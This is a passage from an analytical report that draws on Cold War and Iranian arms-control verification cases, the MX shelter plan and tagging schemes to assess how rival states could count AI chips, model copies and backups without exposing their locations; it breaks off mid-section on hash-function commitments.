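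Soviet behaviour fits the military explanation fairly well. President Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies plan would have let each side fly over the other's territory, and Moscow rejected it as a cover for spying. Four years later it accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no important forces to expose, so it did not object to all inspections on principle. In talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union feared that compulsory inspections would become espionage. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, for which the two sides could not agree on inspections.

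American negotiators usually demanded more inspection than the Soviet Union would accept. They sometimes proposed inspections they would have thought unsafe at home, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad for it. Historians who count such offers as evidence of American openness therefore overestimate it.

### From the Freeze proposal to SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspectors checking on each side's territory. The Soviet Union refused. American officials also concluded in private that they did not want Soviet inspectors in American factories, where the inspectors might learn about warhead design and the devices that helped warheads get past defences.

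In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first SALT agreements, which relied on each side's own means of observation rather than inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites. By then the United States was confident it could check Soviet compliance from orbit, so it dropped its demand for inspections, which had been a major obstacle to agreement.

The Soviet Union might have rejected the Freeze in 1964 and reached an agreement in 1972 even if it had not feared inspectors. As Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, the Freeze would have locked in an American lead, and by 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in missile launchers. American spy satellites had also been returning photographs since 1960, so by 1972 satellite monitoring was better and more trusted, but not new.

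The terms of SALT are better evidence. The Freeze would have limited missiles, which satellites could not count once they were in silos or storage. In SALT, the two sides instead limited launchers, meaning the silos and submarines themselves, because each side could count those by satellite without the other side's help. The same approach to AI would limit large buildings or their electricity supply, but not model weights.

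### The two rounds of INF talks

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of land-based missiles. Satellites were less useful for monitoring these than for monitoring missiles in silos, because the banned missiles were smaller and their launchers could drive away at night. Both sides thought a ban would need inspectors.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere" at any site connected with missiles. Officials nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have entitled Soviet inspectors to visit a breakfast cereal factory. The Soviet Union thought inspectors would use this access to find the strengths and weaknesses of weapons that the treaty did not ban. The American government eventually reached a similar conclusion about its own sites, where Soviet inspectors might learn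 about stealth aircraft, radar and manufacturing methods. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections at all.

One problem was a Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The two looked alike from outside and had identical first stages. Inspectors could have told them apart by opening every canister, but they would also have learned a great deal about the SS-25. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage, where the missiles differed, without opening the canister. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed permanent monitoring at only one production site on each side.

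In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the scanner raised the chance of detecting a banned missile without letting inspectors learn much more. Both sides knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, and accepted this. Trust in the scanner was also limited, and Soviet officials later complained that its images covered a few centimetres more of the missile than the treaty allowed.

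Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power between the rounds, in 1985, and Soviet leaders began to suspect that their generals were using secrecy to hide disorder. In August 1986, when the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him. By April 1987 Gorbachev was offering more intrusive inspections than Washington wanted, though some of these offers were probably bluffs.

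We can't tell from the INF talks how much the scanner contributed on its own, because a different Soviet leader might have rejected it and Gorbachev might have accepted something cruder. The talks do show that a government can overestimate what inspectors would learn. Soviet agencies that reviewed their earlier fears decided they had been exaggerated. Advice on how dangerous openness would be had come mainly from generals whose jobs depended on secrecy.

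### Why both sides declared where their missiles were

Under the INF Treaty, START I (1991) and New START (2010), Washington and Moscow told each other which bases held the weapons each treaty covered and how many were at each base. They also exchanged geographic coordinates. Both governments shared this information for decades, even though it looks like a target list to an attacker.

Part of the explanation is that each side already knew where the other's fixed silos were. A silo takes months to dig, satellites photographed the work, and the finished silo cannot move. To protect the missiles inside, their owner relied on concrete and on the option of launching before the enemy's warheads arrived, neither of which required the location to be secret. This does not explain the declarations of INF missiles, whose launchers could move. Those declarations were tolerable because both sides had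 to destroy the missiles within three years, after which the lists were useless to an attacker.

Another explanation is that submarines stayed hidden. The START treaties required each side to declare its missile submarines, their launch tubes and their home ports, but not their patrol locations. Even if an attacker had destroyed every declared silo, it would still have faced retaliation from the sea. This explains why a government could accept having its silos listed, whereas the first explanation shows only that listing them made little difference. North Korea had no comparable reserve and feared that declaring its nuclear sites would provide a target list (see "Committing to a full declaration and revealing it piece by piece").

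Mobile missiles on land are a harder test, because their locations were not permanently known and they could not hide under the sea. The Soviet Union had put some of its long-range missiles on trucks and trains so that an attacker could not find them all. The United States had considered moving its own MX missiles among a large number of shelters (see "Proving how many without showing where"). START I had to make mobile missiles countable without making them easy to destroy. For missiles on trucks, it worked as follows:

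- Each group of up to ten launchers had a declared home area of no more than 5 square kilometres, where inspectors and satellites could count them.
- Around the home areas of each base lay a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, a little smaller than England, in which the launchers could move.
- In a crisis, either side could disperse its launchers for as long as it liked. The treaty set no limit on how many could go or how often.

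If one warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres of where it explodes, an area of about 79 square kilometres, it could destroy all ten launchers at home. Once the launchers had dispersed over the largest area allowed, an attacker who did not know where they were would need about 1,600 such warheads to cover that area, even if the circles of destruction fitted together without gaps or overlaps.

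The count therefore left launchers in their home areas exposed to a surprise attack. This risk was bearable because some launchers were usually away and the submarines remained as a reserve. Dispersing the launchers in a crisis is also dangerous, since a rival that sees the home areas empty may think an attack is coming and strike while it still can.

AI rivals could copy part of this arrangement by declaring their backups in normal times and keeping the right to move them in a crisis. Moving a file takes minutes. But a file, unlike a launcher, can be in two places at once, so a count of backups would be much less informative than a count of launchers. Chips are more like launchers in this respect, but they cannot run while being trucked to a new site.

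### Did New START expose Russia's bombers?

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled into Russia in trucks. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed around ten of them. A claim soon spread that the bombers had been outside because New START required Russia to keep them visible to American satellites.

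New START did not require Russia to park its bombers in the open. Article X forbids each side to use concealment that hinders the other's satellites from checking compliance, but it exempts "environmental shelters" for strategic weapons, so Russia could have built hangars. Russia had also suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, more than two years before Ukraine's attack. Some of the aircraft that Ukraine hit were Tu-22M3 bombers, which the treaty did not cover.

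The claim may come from an older rule in START I, which let each side ask the other, a limited number of times a year, to display in the open all the heavy bombers at a chosen base. That treaty expired in 2009, and New START did not repeat the rule.

Ukraine also didn't need a treaty declaration to find the bases. They had been in use since Soviet times, and commercial satellites regularly photographed the aircraft on them. Hangars would have made the bombers harder for drones to hit, but bombers are large, hangars are expensive, and the United States also parks many of its bombers outside. The attack does show that a bargain between two rivals cannot remove all the risk of exposure. Washington could have kept every promise it had made to Moscow, and Ukraine would still have been free to attack the exposed bombers.

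### Iran's declared sites and the attacks of June 2025

States that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA and admit its inspectors. Disclosing to an international agency should be safer than disclosing to a rival. Most of these states have no enemy that wants to bomb their reactors, but Iran does. Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

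Iranian officials said inspections had helped the attackers aim, although some of the sites had been easy to locate for years. On 28 June the deputy speaker of parliament, Hamidreza Haji Babaei, announced that Iran would bar the agency's cameras and its head, Rafael Grossi. Azernews' *Iran bans IAEA chief's visit, halts camera access to nuclear sites* (2025) quotes him as saying there was evidence that information collected at the facilities had gone to Israel. Dawn's *Iran to bar IAEA chief, cameras from nuclear sites* (2025) reports that the evidence was sensitive data found in documents Iran had obtained from Israel.

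*Iranian official accuses IAEA of tipping Israel off about nuclear sites* (2025) reports a more specific example from Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. He said that the first site Israel attacked was a plant making fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, and that the strike hit exactly the test room the IAEA had helped to equip.

Grossi called the accusations lies. According to the Jerusalem Post, he said that the sites were well known to the public, as was much of what went on inside them. He also rejected a separate complaint that the agency's criticism of Iran had given Israel an excuse to attack. His warnings, he said, "could never be conceived as a justification" for war (Stickings, 2025). RUSI notes that Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for attacking.

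Iranian data in Israeli files would not prove that an inspector supplied it, because Israeli agents had stolen a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. The test room is more suggestive, because a satellite could not have shown what was in it, but Iranian staff also knew what was there. None of this is good evidence of a leak. Grossi's answer also has a weakness, because inspections could have helped an attacker even if nobody leaked anything. Much of what the public knew about the plants came from the agency's own regular reports.

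IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) counts 22 declared nuclear facilities in Iran. The agency assessed that the June attacks had affected eight of them, and Iran said they had also struck a ninth. The other 13, including most of the research reactors and the Bushehr power station, were unaffected. The attackers chose enrichment plants, sites that processed uranium or made fuel, and an unfinished heavy-water reactor. They chose these sites for their function rather than because they were declared, but they needed to know what each site did, and a declaration contains that information.

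The ninth facility is a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), though diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex that was targeted. If the plant was hit, as Iran says, the attackers did not get its exact position from the IAEA.

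Israel also struck workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (2)* (2025) says that one of them, in Isfahan, previously had agency cameras under the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran had ended the agency's access to such workshops in February 2021, so anything the cameras had revealed was at least four years old, but the building's location had not changed.

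Writers on arms control had foreseen this danger. Coe and Vaynman observed in 2019 that the 2015 deal allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. They thought easy access to the bases might have given the United States targeting information for a later war. They cite Austin Long's 2015 Washington Post article, "If You Really Want to Bomb Iran, Take the Deal".

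### Access to Iran's sites since the attacks

The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. JURIST's *Iran to cooperate with UN nuclear watchdog despite security concerns* quotes the reason given, that the agency "plays a role in preparing for war and aggression". Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new procedures in September. In November, Grossi told the agency's board that inspectors had since returned to many of the undamaged sites (IAEA (2025)), but they had not returned to the bombed ones. Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, defended treating the bombed sites differently, saying that the attackers were threatening to return and that the damaged sites were unsafe even for Iranian staff. The board passed a resolution against Iran on 20 November, and Iran ended the September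 agreement the same day.

American and Israeli attacks resumed on 28 February 2026, and the agency again stopped its work. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that, as of November, the agency had inspected only Bushehr in the latest quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and said there was no technical reason inspectors could not return. Iran replied that talks could not go ahead while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also demanded confidentiality for what inspectors learn, and complained of an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme.

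The attackers also lost information. The bombs destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but nobody outside Iran can say where its most highly enriched uranium is. The agency estimated that stock at 440.9 kilograms on the day the attacks began. It is compact enough to move, and the inspections that tracked it ended with the first strike. An attacker that relies on inspectors to find movable targets has to destroy all of them at once, because it will not get new locations from inspectors afterward.

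RUSI warns that other governments may now conclude that openness helps an enemy find targets or justify an attack. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, asked his French counterpart what guarantee Iran would have against another attack if it cooperated, which the commentary calls an entirely reasonable question. The commentary suggests giving inspected sites special protection in international law, but notes that this would also prohibit attacks on a site that posed an imminent threat. A legal ban would deter an attack only if somebody were willing to enforce it against a country as powerful as the United States.

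### What the choice of cases hides

Coe and Vaynman chose cases that differ in period, weapons and countries. They picked the Cold War pairs because the cases in each pair seemed to differ in only one factor, although other factors also differed somewhat in both pairs. They did not draw cases at random from all arms negotiations, so the cases show that the trade-off can block an agreement but not how often it does. The cases also don't rule out that some governments simply wanted more weapons.

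History is also a biased guide to how dangerous disclosure is. States that expect a rival to exploit an inspection refuse it, which leaves no record of what the rival would have done. The disclosures that took place are therefore mostly those that looked safe beforehand, so START's uneventful history doesn't show that declaring locations is generally harmless.

Defeated or closely watched states are more informative, because they had less freedom to refuse.

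| State that opened its sites | Who received the information | Did an attack use it? | Could the state have inflicted unacceptable damage in return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany in the 1920s | The victorious Allies | No known case | No |
| Soviet Union and United States, under INF and START | Each other | No | Yes |
| Iraq in the 1990s | UN inspectors, some working with the CIA | Probably in part, in 1998 | No |
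| Iran before June 2025 | IAEA | Alleged by Iran, unproven | No |

Weakness did not always lead to an attack, since the Allies inspected a nearly disarmed Germany without bombing it. But the two states whose inspected sites were attacked both faced stronger enemies that already wanted to stop their weapons programmes. Those enemies might have attacked without any inspections. Israel did not need inspections to find Iraq's Osirak reactor, which it bombed in 1981, because the location was publicly known. There are too few cases to separate the effect of the information from the effect of the hostility.

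The governments in these cases could all survive the loss of the sites they opened. The Soviet Union would still have had submarines without its silos, and Iran still had an army and missiles to fire at Israel without its enrichment plants. An AI system that ran entirely in the data centres it declared would have had no such fallback, and no state in the record has disclosed everything it needed to survive.

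## Proving how many without showing where

Between 1979 and 1981 the US Air Force worked on a missile force that the Soviet Union could count but not find. An AI rival that wants to prove its strength without exposing itself faces the same problem, and the Air Force plan is still the most fully developed attempt to solve it.

### The MX shelters

The MX was a new long-range missile that carried ten warheads. Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy missiles in ordinary silos, so the Carter administration decided to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a separate cluster of 23 shelters for each missile, with the shelters about a mile apart. The missile would occupy one shelter and decoys the other 22, and a huge truck would move them around the cluster.

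The Soviet Union could have checked the total as follows:

1. Workers would assemble the missiles slowly and in the open at one site, where Soviet satellites could count them.
2. Each missile would travel to its cluster along a special road, the only one able to carry it.
3. Workers would close off the cluster with an earth barrier. Anyone who wanted to bring in another missile would have to remove the barrier, and satellites would notice.
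4. For an inspection, crews would move the missile to the cluster's maintenance building and leave a decoy in every shelter. They would then clear 5 feet of earth from each roof and lift out two concrete hatches.
5. The hatches would stay open for two days. The decoys had notches under the hatches, so a satellite could see through them and confirm that the shelter held no missile.
6. Crews would close the roofs. The truck would then visit every shelter, leaving the missile at one and pretending to leave it at the others.

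The first three steps establish the total without revealing where any missile is. Soule and Davison (1979), in *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, add some precautions. Workers would build the decoys inside the shelter area, so that nobody watching the entrance could confuse a decoy with a missile. The area would contain no building where anyone could assemble a missile.

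Opening the roofs is riskier, because it shows that the missile must be in the maintenance building, outside its hardened shelter. The procedure takes seven days, so if each of the 200 clusters went through it once a year, about four missiles would be exposed on an average day. Opening every cluster at once would expose the entire force. Inspecting a few clusters at a time works only because the barriers stop the owner from moving an extra missile into a cluster the satellites have already checked.

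GAO's *The MX Weapon System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, concluded that controlling how missiles were assembled and brought in should be enough to prevent hidden missiles, and that the hatches seemed unnecessary. The Air Force estimated that the extra features, including the hatches and barriers, would cost about $1 billion. GAO objected to the expense and the yearly digging, but the danger of exposing missiles is another reason to count them only at the entrance.

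Step 6 makes the missiles' locations uncertain again. OTA estimated that the trucks could reshuffle the entire force in 9 to 12 hours, so a spy's months of work locating missiles would be worthless by the next day. But reshuffling would not have helped if the Soviet Union had found a way to detect missiles quickly from orbit, because it could have located them again.

### What the shelters would have cost each side

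An attacker who did not know which shelter held the missile would have to send one warhead to each of the 23 shelters to destroy the missile's ten warheads, whereas two would be enough against a missile in a known silo. The Air Force also considered hiding a small anti-missile system in each cluster to shoot down the first warhead aimed at the real missile. The attacker would then need two warheads for every shelter, or 46 for each missile. The anti-missile system would have had to look just like the missile and the decoys, and the United States would have had to amend or leave the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

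OTA estimated that the basic system would cost $37.2 billion to develop and build, in 1980 dollars. That would have bought enough shelters only if the Soviet Union could use no more than about 3,000 warheads against them. If each warhead had an 85 per cent chance of destroying its target, 3,000 warheads would destroy about 2,550 shelters and leave about 89 missiles. OTA thought the Soviet Union could have 7,000 warheads available by 1990. It could then have aimed one warhead at every shelter and a second at about half of them, leaving about 17 missiles.

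To keep 100 missiles after an attack, the United States would have had to build more shelters as the Soviet arsenal grew:

| Soviet warheads available | MX missiles | Shelters | Cost to develop and build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 200 | 4,600 | $37.2 billion |
| 7,000 | 360 | 8,250 | $52.9 billion |
| 12,000 | 550 | 12,500 | $71.1 billion |

Soule and Davison estimated that a similar system would cost $27 billion if the Soviet Union had 3,900 warheads and $63 billion if it had 23,000. The United States would also have had to choose the number of shelters years before it knew how many warheads they would face. A treaty limiting Soviet warheads would have solved this, but *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of the OTA study, warns that Moscow could have demanded large concessions in return, knowing how badly Washington needed the treaty. Keeping the missiles' locations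 secret was therefore useful only if the number of Soviet warheads was limited and known.

### Making the decoys convincing

OTA lists ten kinds of physical sign that could give a missile away. The missile and its launcher weighed about 230 tonnes, enough to tilt the ground measurably. They would also give off heat, radiation and chemical vapours, and distort the magnetic field nearby. The decoy was a concrete arch with the same weight, centre of gravity and external magnetic field. Shelters without a missile might need dummy electrical loads, since one with a missile used 10 to 20 kilowatts. Crews would have to spend the same time and use the same equipment at every shelter, and avoid revealing anything in conversation.

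Distance helped hide the missile, but the public would have been allowed almost everywhere outside the small fenced plot around each shelter. The magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so it is more than a million times stronger at 100 feet than at two miles. A sensor buried in the road would get even closer. If it could distinguish a truck carrying the missile from one carrying a decoy, a single sensor halfway along the road would show which half of the cluster held the missile, and the attacker would need 11 or 12 warheads instead of 23.

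If the designers had missed even one sign that distinguished the missiles from the decoys, a rival could have located all 200 missiles and attacked them with 200 warheads. The Air Force might never have learned of the flaw, because the rival would have had good reason to keep it secret. OTA thought the decoys might work but said nobody could be confident before full-scale tests, which the Air Force planned for 1982 and 1983.

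### Why the United States dropped the plan

Those tests came too late to matter. On 2 October 1981, President Ronald Reagan rejected the MX shelters and every similar scheme (Reagan Library, 1981). *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1981) gives the alternative as 100 missiles, with the first 36 in existing silos.

The physicist Charles Townes led a committee that had reviewed the options. In WGBH's *Problems Presented to Townes Commission*, Townes recalls that the committee found no safe way of basing the missile, "and certainly not the multiple protective shelter". Later in the same interview, which also appears as American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Charles H. Townes* (1987), he calls the shelters an intelligent idea that more accurate missiles with more warheads had made obsolete. The number of warheads was probably the bigger problem, since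 OTA's calculations already assumed that any working warhead would destroy the shelter it was aimed at.

The plan also had political drawbacks. OTA thought construction could bring up to 250,000 people into a thinly populated region and ruin thousands of square miles of grazing land. Soule and Davison had warned that the public might reject the shelters. The method of counting the missiles does not seem to have been a reason for dropping the plan, but nobody tested that method against a suspicious rival.

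### Counting with tags

The MX count depended on watching every missile enter a new and closed area. That method wouldn't work for weapons that armies had already spread over a continent. In the late 1980s, negotiators were considering limits on more than 140,000 tanks, aircraft and other items in 21 countries.

Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, point out that a ban is easier to check than a limit, because seeing one banned weapon proves a violation, while seeing one weapon proves nothing if a country may have 1,000. Fetter and Garwin (1990), in *Tags*, explain how to give a limit the same advantage. Each permitted item gets a tag that nobody can copy or move to another item, and the two sides issue only as many tags as the limit allows. Any item without a tag is then a violation.

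Inspectors can therefore check a total without finding every item. Suppose 5 per cent of the items at a base have no tag. Inspectors who check 100 at random have a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one untagged item. If only 1 per cent have no tag, the chance is 63 per cent. But this works only for items that inspectors might see, so it would not expose an untagged missile in a warehouse that nobody visits.

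Owners may also refuse to attach anything to their weapons. In *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017) revisit the buddy tag, which stays next to a warhead without touching it. When inspectors choose a site at short notice, the owner must show one tag for every warhead there. A motion sensor in the tag reveals whether someone has just brought it from another site. The inspectors learn how many warheads are at that site without needing a list of what is at the others.

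### Decoys for weights and for data centres

Model weights are much easier to hide than missiles. Without the key, a properly encrypted file looks like random numbers, so a drive filled with random numbers makes a good decoy for a backup. If a 2-terabyte drive costs $300, the drives for 4,600 places would cost about $1.4 million. The owner would still have to protect the key, since the backups are useless if an attacker destroys every copy of it. But a key is short enough to write on a card, and the owner can hide several copies.

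The people who handle the drives could still give the real ones away, as missile crews could have. A courier who takes more care with one package than with the others could reveal that it holds a real drive, even if the drives are encrypted. The owner would do better not to tell the couriers which drives are real.

A decoy data centre is far more expensive, because it has to use as much electricity as a real one and give off as much heat. Racks of electric heaters could match both without any chips. At $50 a megawatt-hour, a 1-gigawatt decoy would use about $440 million of electricity a year. Surrounding one real site with 22 decoys, as in an MX cluster, would take 22 gigawatts and cost about $9.6 billion a year. The decoys would also need convincing network traffic, deliveries and staff.

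The cost is manageable at a small scale. The four servers in the earlier example, which could run one copy of a large model, draw about 26 kilowatts. Electricity for 22 decoys of that size would cost about $250,000 a year.

The owner could instead hide a system among data centres that already serve customers. The owner could then move the system by sending only its weights to another site. To conceal which transfer was real, the owner could send files of the same size to all 23 sites, just as the MX truck would have stopped at every shelter. At the earlier figure of 27 minutes per transfer, this would take about ten hours over a single connection, roughly as long as reshuffling the missiles.

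Hiding a system among working data centres protects it by forcing an attacker to hit every possible site, including those that run hospitals and banks. That is a serious moral drawback, and the MX plan shared it. OTA calculated that fallout from an attack on the shelters could kill from fewer than 5 million to more than 20 million people, depending largely on the wind.

### Three ways to count chips

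Rivals would first have to agree on what to count. The MX plan ran into this problem because Soviet negotiators counted each shelter as a missile launcher, while the Americans counted only the equipment that could fire a missile. For AI chips, Scher and Thiergart use the definition from American export controls, which depends on a chip's performance and on whether its maker sells it for data centres.

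Inspectors could then attach tags to the chips, or to sealed racks of them, and check a random sample. Owners could instead record every chip and its location in a register and report each sale or move. A register is easier to search than a set of tags, but anyone who obtains it has a complete list of targets. Owners could reduce this danger by sealing the addresses and opening only a few at a time (see "Committing to a full declaration and revealing it piece by piece").

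*Anonymous attestation* would let chips report that they exist without giving their location. The maker builds a secret key into each chip and certifies it. Since the early 2000s, cryptographers have known how a device can prove that it holds a certified key without showing which one. For each count, the rival announces a new random number, and every chip combines it with its own key to produce a code. A chip that answers twice produces the same code both times, so the number of different codes equals the number of chips that answered. Nobody can match codes from different counts to follow a chip from one count to the next.

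| Method | What the rival learns | How the owner could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | What is at the sites that inspectors visit | Keep untagged chips somewhere else |
| Register | The location of every registered chip | Leave chips off the register |
| Anonymous attestation | How many certified chips answered | Switch chips off to look weaker, or certify fake ones to look stronger |

Each Nvidia H100 chip already contains a secret key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the key would withstand an attack by a capable government. An owner who extracted the keys could use them to answer checks on chips that no longer existed. The rival would also have to trust the maker not to certify keys for chips it had never built. Counting chips this way is different from attesting to what they run (see "Showing intentions without showing targets").

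Anonymous attestation proves only that a rival has *at least* a certain number of chips, because the rival can keep some from attesting. That is enough if the rival wants to prove its strength and get better terms. A treaty limit requires proof that it has *at most* a certain number, so inspectors would have to watch the factories or search for hidden chips. The MX plan could establish a maximum because the Soviet Union would have seen every missile go in.

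### What response times reveal

The delay before a reply arrives limits how far away the chip can be, even if the reply is anonymous. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives one millisecond after the question was sent, the round trip is at most 200 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 100 kilometres away. It is probably closer, because cables don't run straight and equipment adds delays.

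Scher and Thiergart suggest using this effect deliberately. Chips would respond to servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where each chip was. A circle with a radius of 100 kilometres has about the area of Belgium, which is too large to bomb but still narrows down the chip's location. Replies to several servers would narrow it further, to the area where the circles overlap.

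An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light in the fibre, so the chip can appear farther away than it is, but not closer. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. Adding nine milliseconds to a one-millisecond reply would therefore widen the limit from 100 to 1,000 kilometres. The delay hides the chip better but weakens the proof that it is where its owner says.

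Simple delays are easy to defeat. If they are random, the rival can ask a thousand times and keep the fastest answer. If every chip waits for the same known time, the rival can subtract it. The owner would be safer collecting all the replies at a relay and sending them together at an agreed time, which would reveal only how far away the relay could be. The rival would still get an anonymous count but could no longer check where the chips were. Rivals who need only a total can therefore avoid the timing leak, but proving that chips have not left a country requires accepting some of it.

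### How an attacker could use a true total

Suppose an attacker has found five backups of an AI system and is sure it can destroy all five. As in the earlier example, it will attack only if it is at least 99 per cent certain of success. The attacker holds back while it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a sixth backup, but attacks if the defender proves that there are exactly five.

Proof that there were six backups would have had the opposite effect, and might have deterred even an attacker who had been sure there were only five. The defender doesn't know how many backups its rival has found, so it can't tell whether proving an exact total will protect it. Proving a minimum is safer, because an attacker who learns that there are "at least five" can't be sure, after finding five, that it has found them all.

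A total also lets an attacker work out how many chips it has not located. If a rival proves that it has a million chips, and satellite pictures suggest that its large sites hold about 900,000, then about 100,000 are somewhere else. If the counts were repeated and the total fell by 40,000 after a strike, the attacker would also know roughly how much damage it had done. The defender could stop the counts in a crisis, but its rival might then suspect that it was preparing an attack.

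Revealing how many weapons are in each area is more dangerous than revealing only the total. The MX plan would have shown that each cluster of 23 shelters contained exactly one missile. If Soviet spies had found 100 of the 200 missiles, the Soviet Union could have sent one warhead to each of those and 23 to each of the other 100 clusters, or 2,400 in all. If the United States had scattered the missiles over the shelters without clusters, the other 100 could have been in any of the remaining 4,500 shelters, and the attacker would still have needed 4,600 warheads. Sealed clusters would have made the force easier to count, but they would also have let an attacker who found one missile ignore the other 22 shelters in its cluster.

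### Why AI proposals ask for locations

Many current proposals for AI agreements would reveal locations on purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into checking what known data centres are doing and making sure there are no hidden ones. The second task is hard without a list of declared sites. If inspectors know only that a country has a million chips, they cannot tell whether a building full of chips is part of that million or a secret addition to it. Tags could settle this for any building the inspectors entered, but the inspectors would still have to find the building.

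Scher and Thiergart propose that countries report where their AI data centres are, let inspectors count the chips, and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. They also suggest moving chips into a small number of data centres, because each site needs guards and monitoring. Companies could still own the chips and use them remotely.

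For weights, they suggest confining a model to one data centre with very strong security, because an agreement about how a model is used has to cover every copy. If one copy gets out, its new owner can run it without monitoring.

These measures make cheating and theft harder, but they create targets. Declaring a site that satellites can already see adds little danger. Moving chips from many small sites to a few large ones adds much more, because it gathers chips that an attacker might never have found into an obvious target, and the owner cannot quickly scatter them again. Confining a model to one building is worse still, since one successful attack could destroy every copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* emphasises confidentiality, but mainly in the sense of protecting models, data and code from unauthorised access, which does not hide a building.

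An agreement could reduce this danger by allowing encrypted backups elsewhere. The owner could split the key among five custodians so that any three of them could restore the model. A thief who stole a drive would get nothing useful, and the owner could recover the model after a strike on the main site. But the rival would want assurance that the owner wasn't secretly restoring extra copies. If the custodians needed the rival's consent to act, the rival could prevent this, but it could also stop the owner from restoring the model after an attack. A neutral custodian might solve the problem if both sides trusted it to judge whether an attack had happened.

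Location checks that use response times might offer a compromise by showing that a chip is in the right region without giving its address. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected that secure versions would take at least two years to develop. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warned in 2025 that many of the technologies it described still did not exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Inspectors and cameras are available now, so declared sites appeal to anyone who wants an agreement soon.

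### Chips, running copies and backups

Chips are the easiest to count. Rivals could probably prove they had at least a certain number with anonymous attestation, once the keys were secure enough. They could also set a believable maximum for chips made in future, if inspectors watched the factories. Older chips are a bigger problem, because millions were already in use in 2024 and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. Soule and Davison similarly worried that the Soviet Union might secretly build extra launchers for mobile missiles and store them in warehouses.

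The closest equivalent to the MX plan would be a closed area with many small computing halls. Inspectors would count the chips at the entrance, and the owner would choose their halls. Heaters would make the empty halls look occupied. This could protect a reserve of a few thousand chips, but not the hundreds of thousands that a large training run might need, because the decoys would use too much power. Chips are also slow to move between halls. The supercomputers that Yandex moved were still out of use more than two weeks after the strikes.

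Running copies of a model are harder to count directly, but limiting the number of chips also limits the number of copies. If each copy needs at least 25 chips, as in the earlier example, 100,000 chips could run no more than 4,000 copies at once. A rival that trusts the chip count can work out this maximum without seeing the weights or knowing where any copy is running.

An owner could prove that it has at least ten backups, but not that it has only ten. To prove the minimum, it would have to show that it wasn't using one file to pass the checks for all ten. It could do this by encoding each copy differently, through a process too slow to repeat while the rival waits for an answer. But no test can rule out an eleventh copy on a drive in a safe. This makes a treaty limit on backups almost impossible to check, unless the weights have never left a closely monitored building. It also protects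 the owner, since an attacker who hears that there are only ten backups can't confirm it.

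## Committing to a full declaration and revealing it piece by piece

To check that a rival's sites hold what the rival claims, inspectors need a list of those sites, but the list would also help an attacker. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019), written with North Korea in mind, proposes a way for a state to commit to the whole list on the first day of talks and disclose it one site at a time.

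Under American proposals for verifying its disarmament, North Korea would first have declared the location, type and status of every nuclear weapon and described every site where it had made, tested, stored or deployed them, probably 100 to 200 sites in all. If the talks had then collapsed, the United States would still have known where the weapons and sites were. But Washington could hardly accept a disarmament deal without a declaration.

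Under the proposal, North Korea would keep the list to itself and publish only a short code calculated from it. The code reveals nothing useful about the sites, but North Korea could not change any entry afterwards without the change showing. Its diplomats could write the code on a piece of paper and bring it to the first meeting.

### Hash functions and commitments

The code comes from a *hash function*, a procedure that turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always produces the same code, and changing one letter produces a completely different one. A good hash function has two further properties:

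- Nobody can feasibly work back from a code to the file. With a 256-bit code, brute force takes about 2²⁵⁶ tries.
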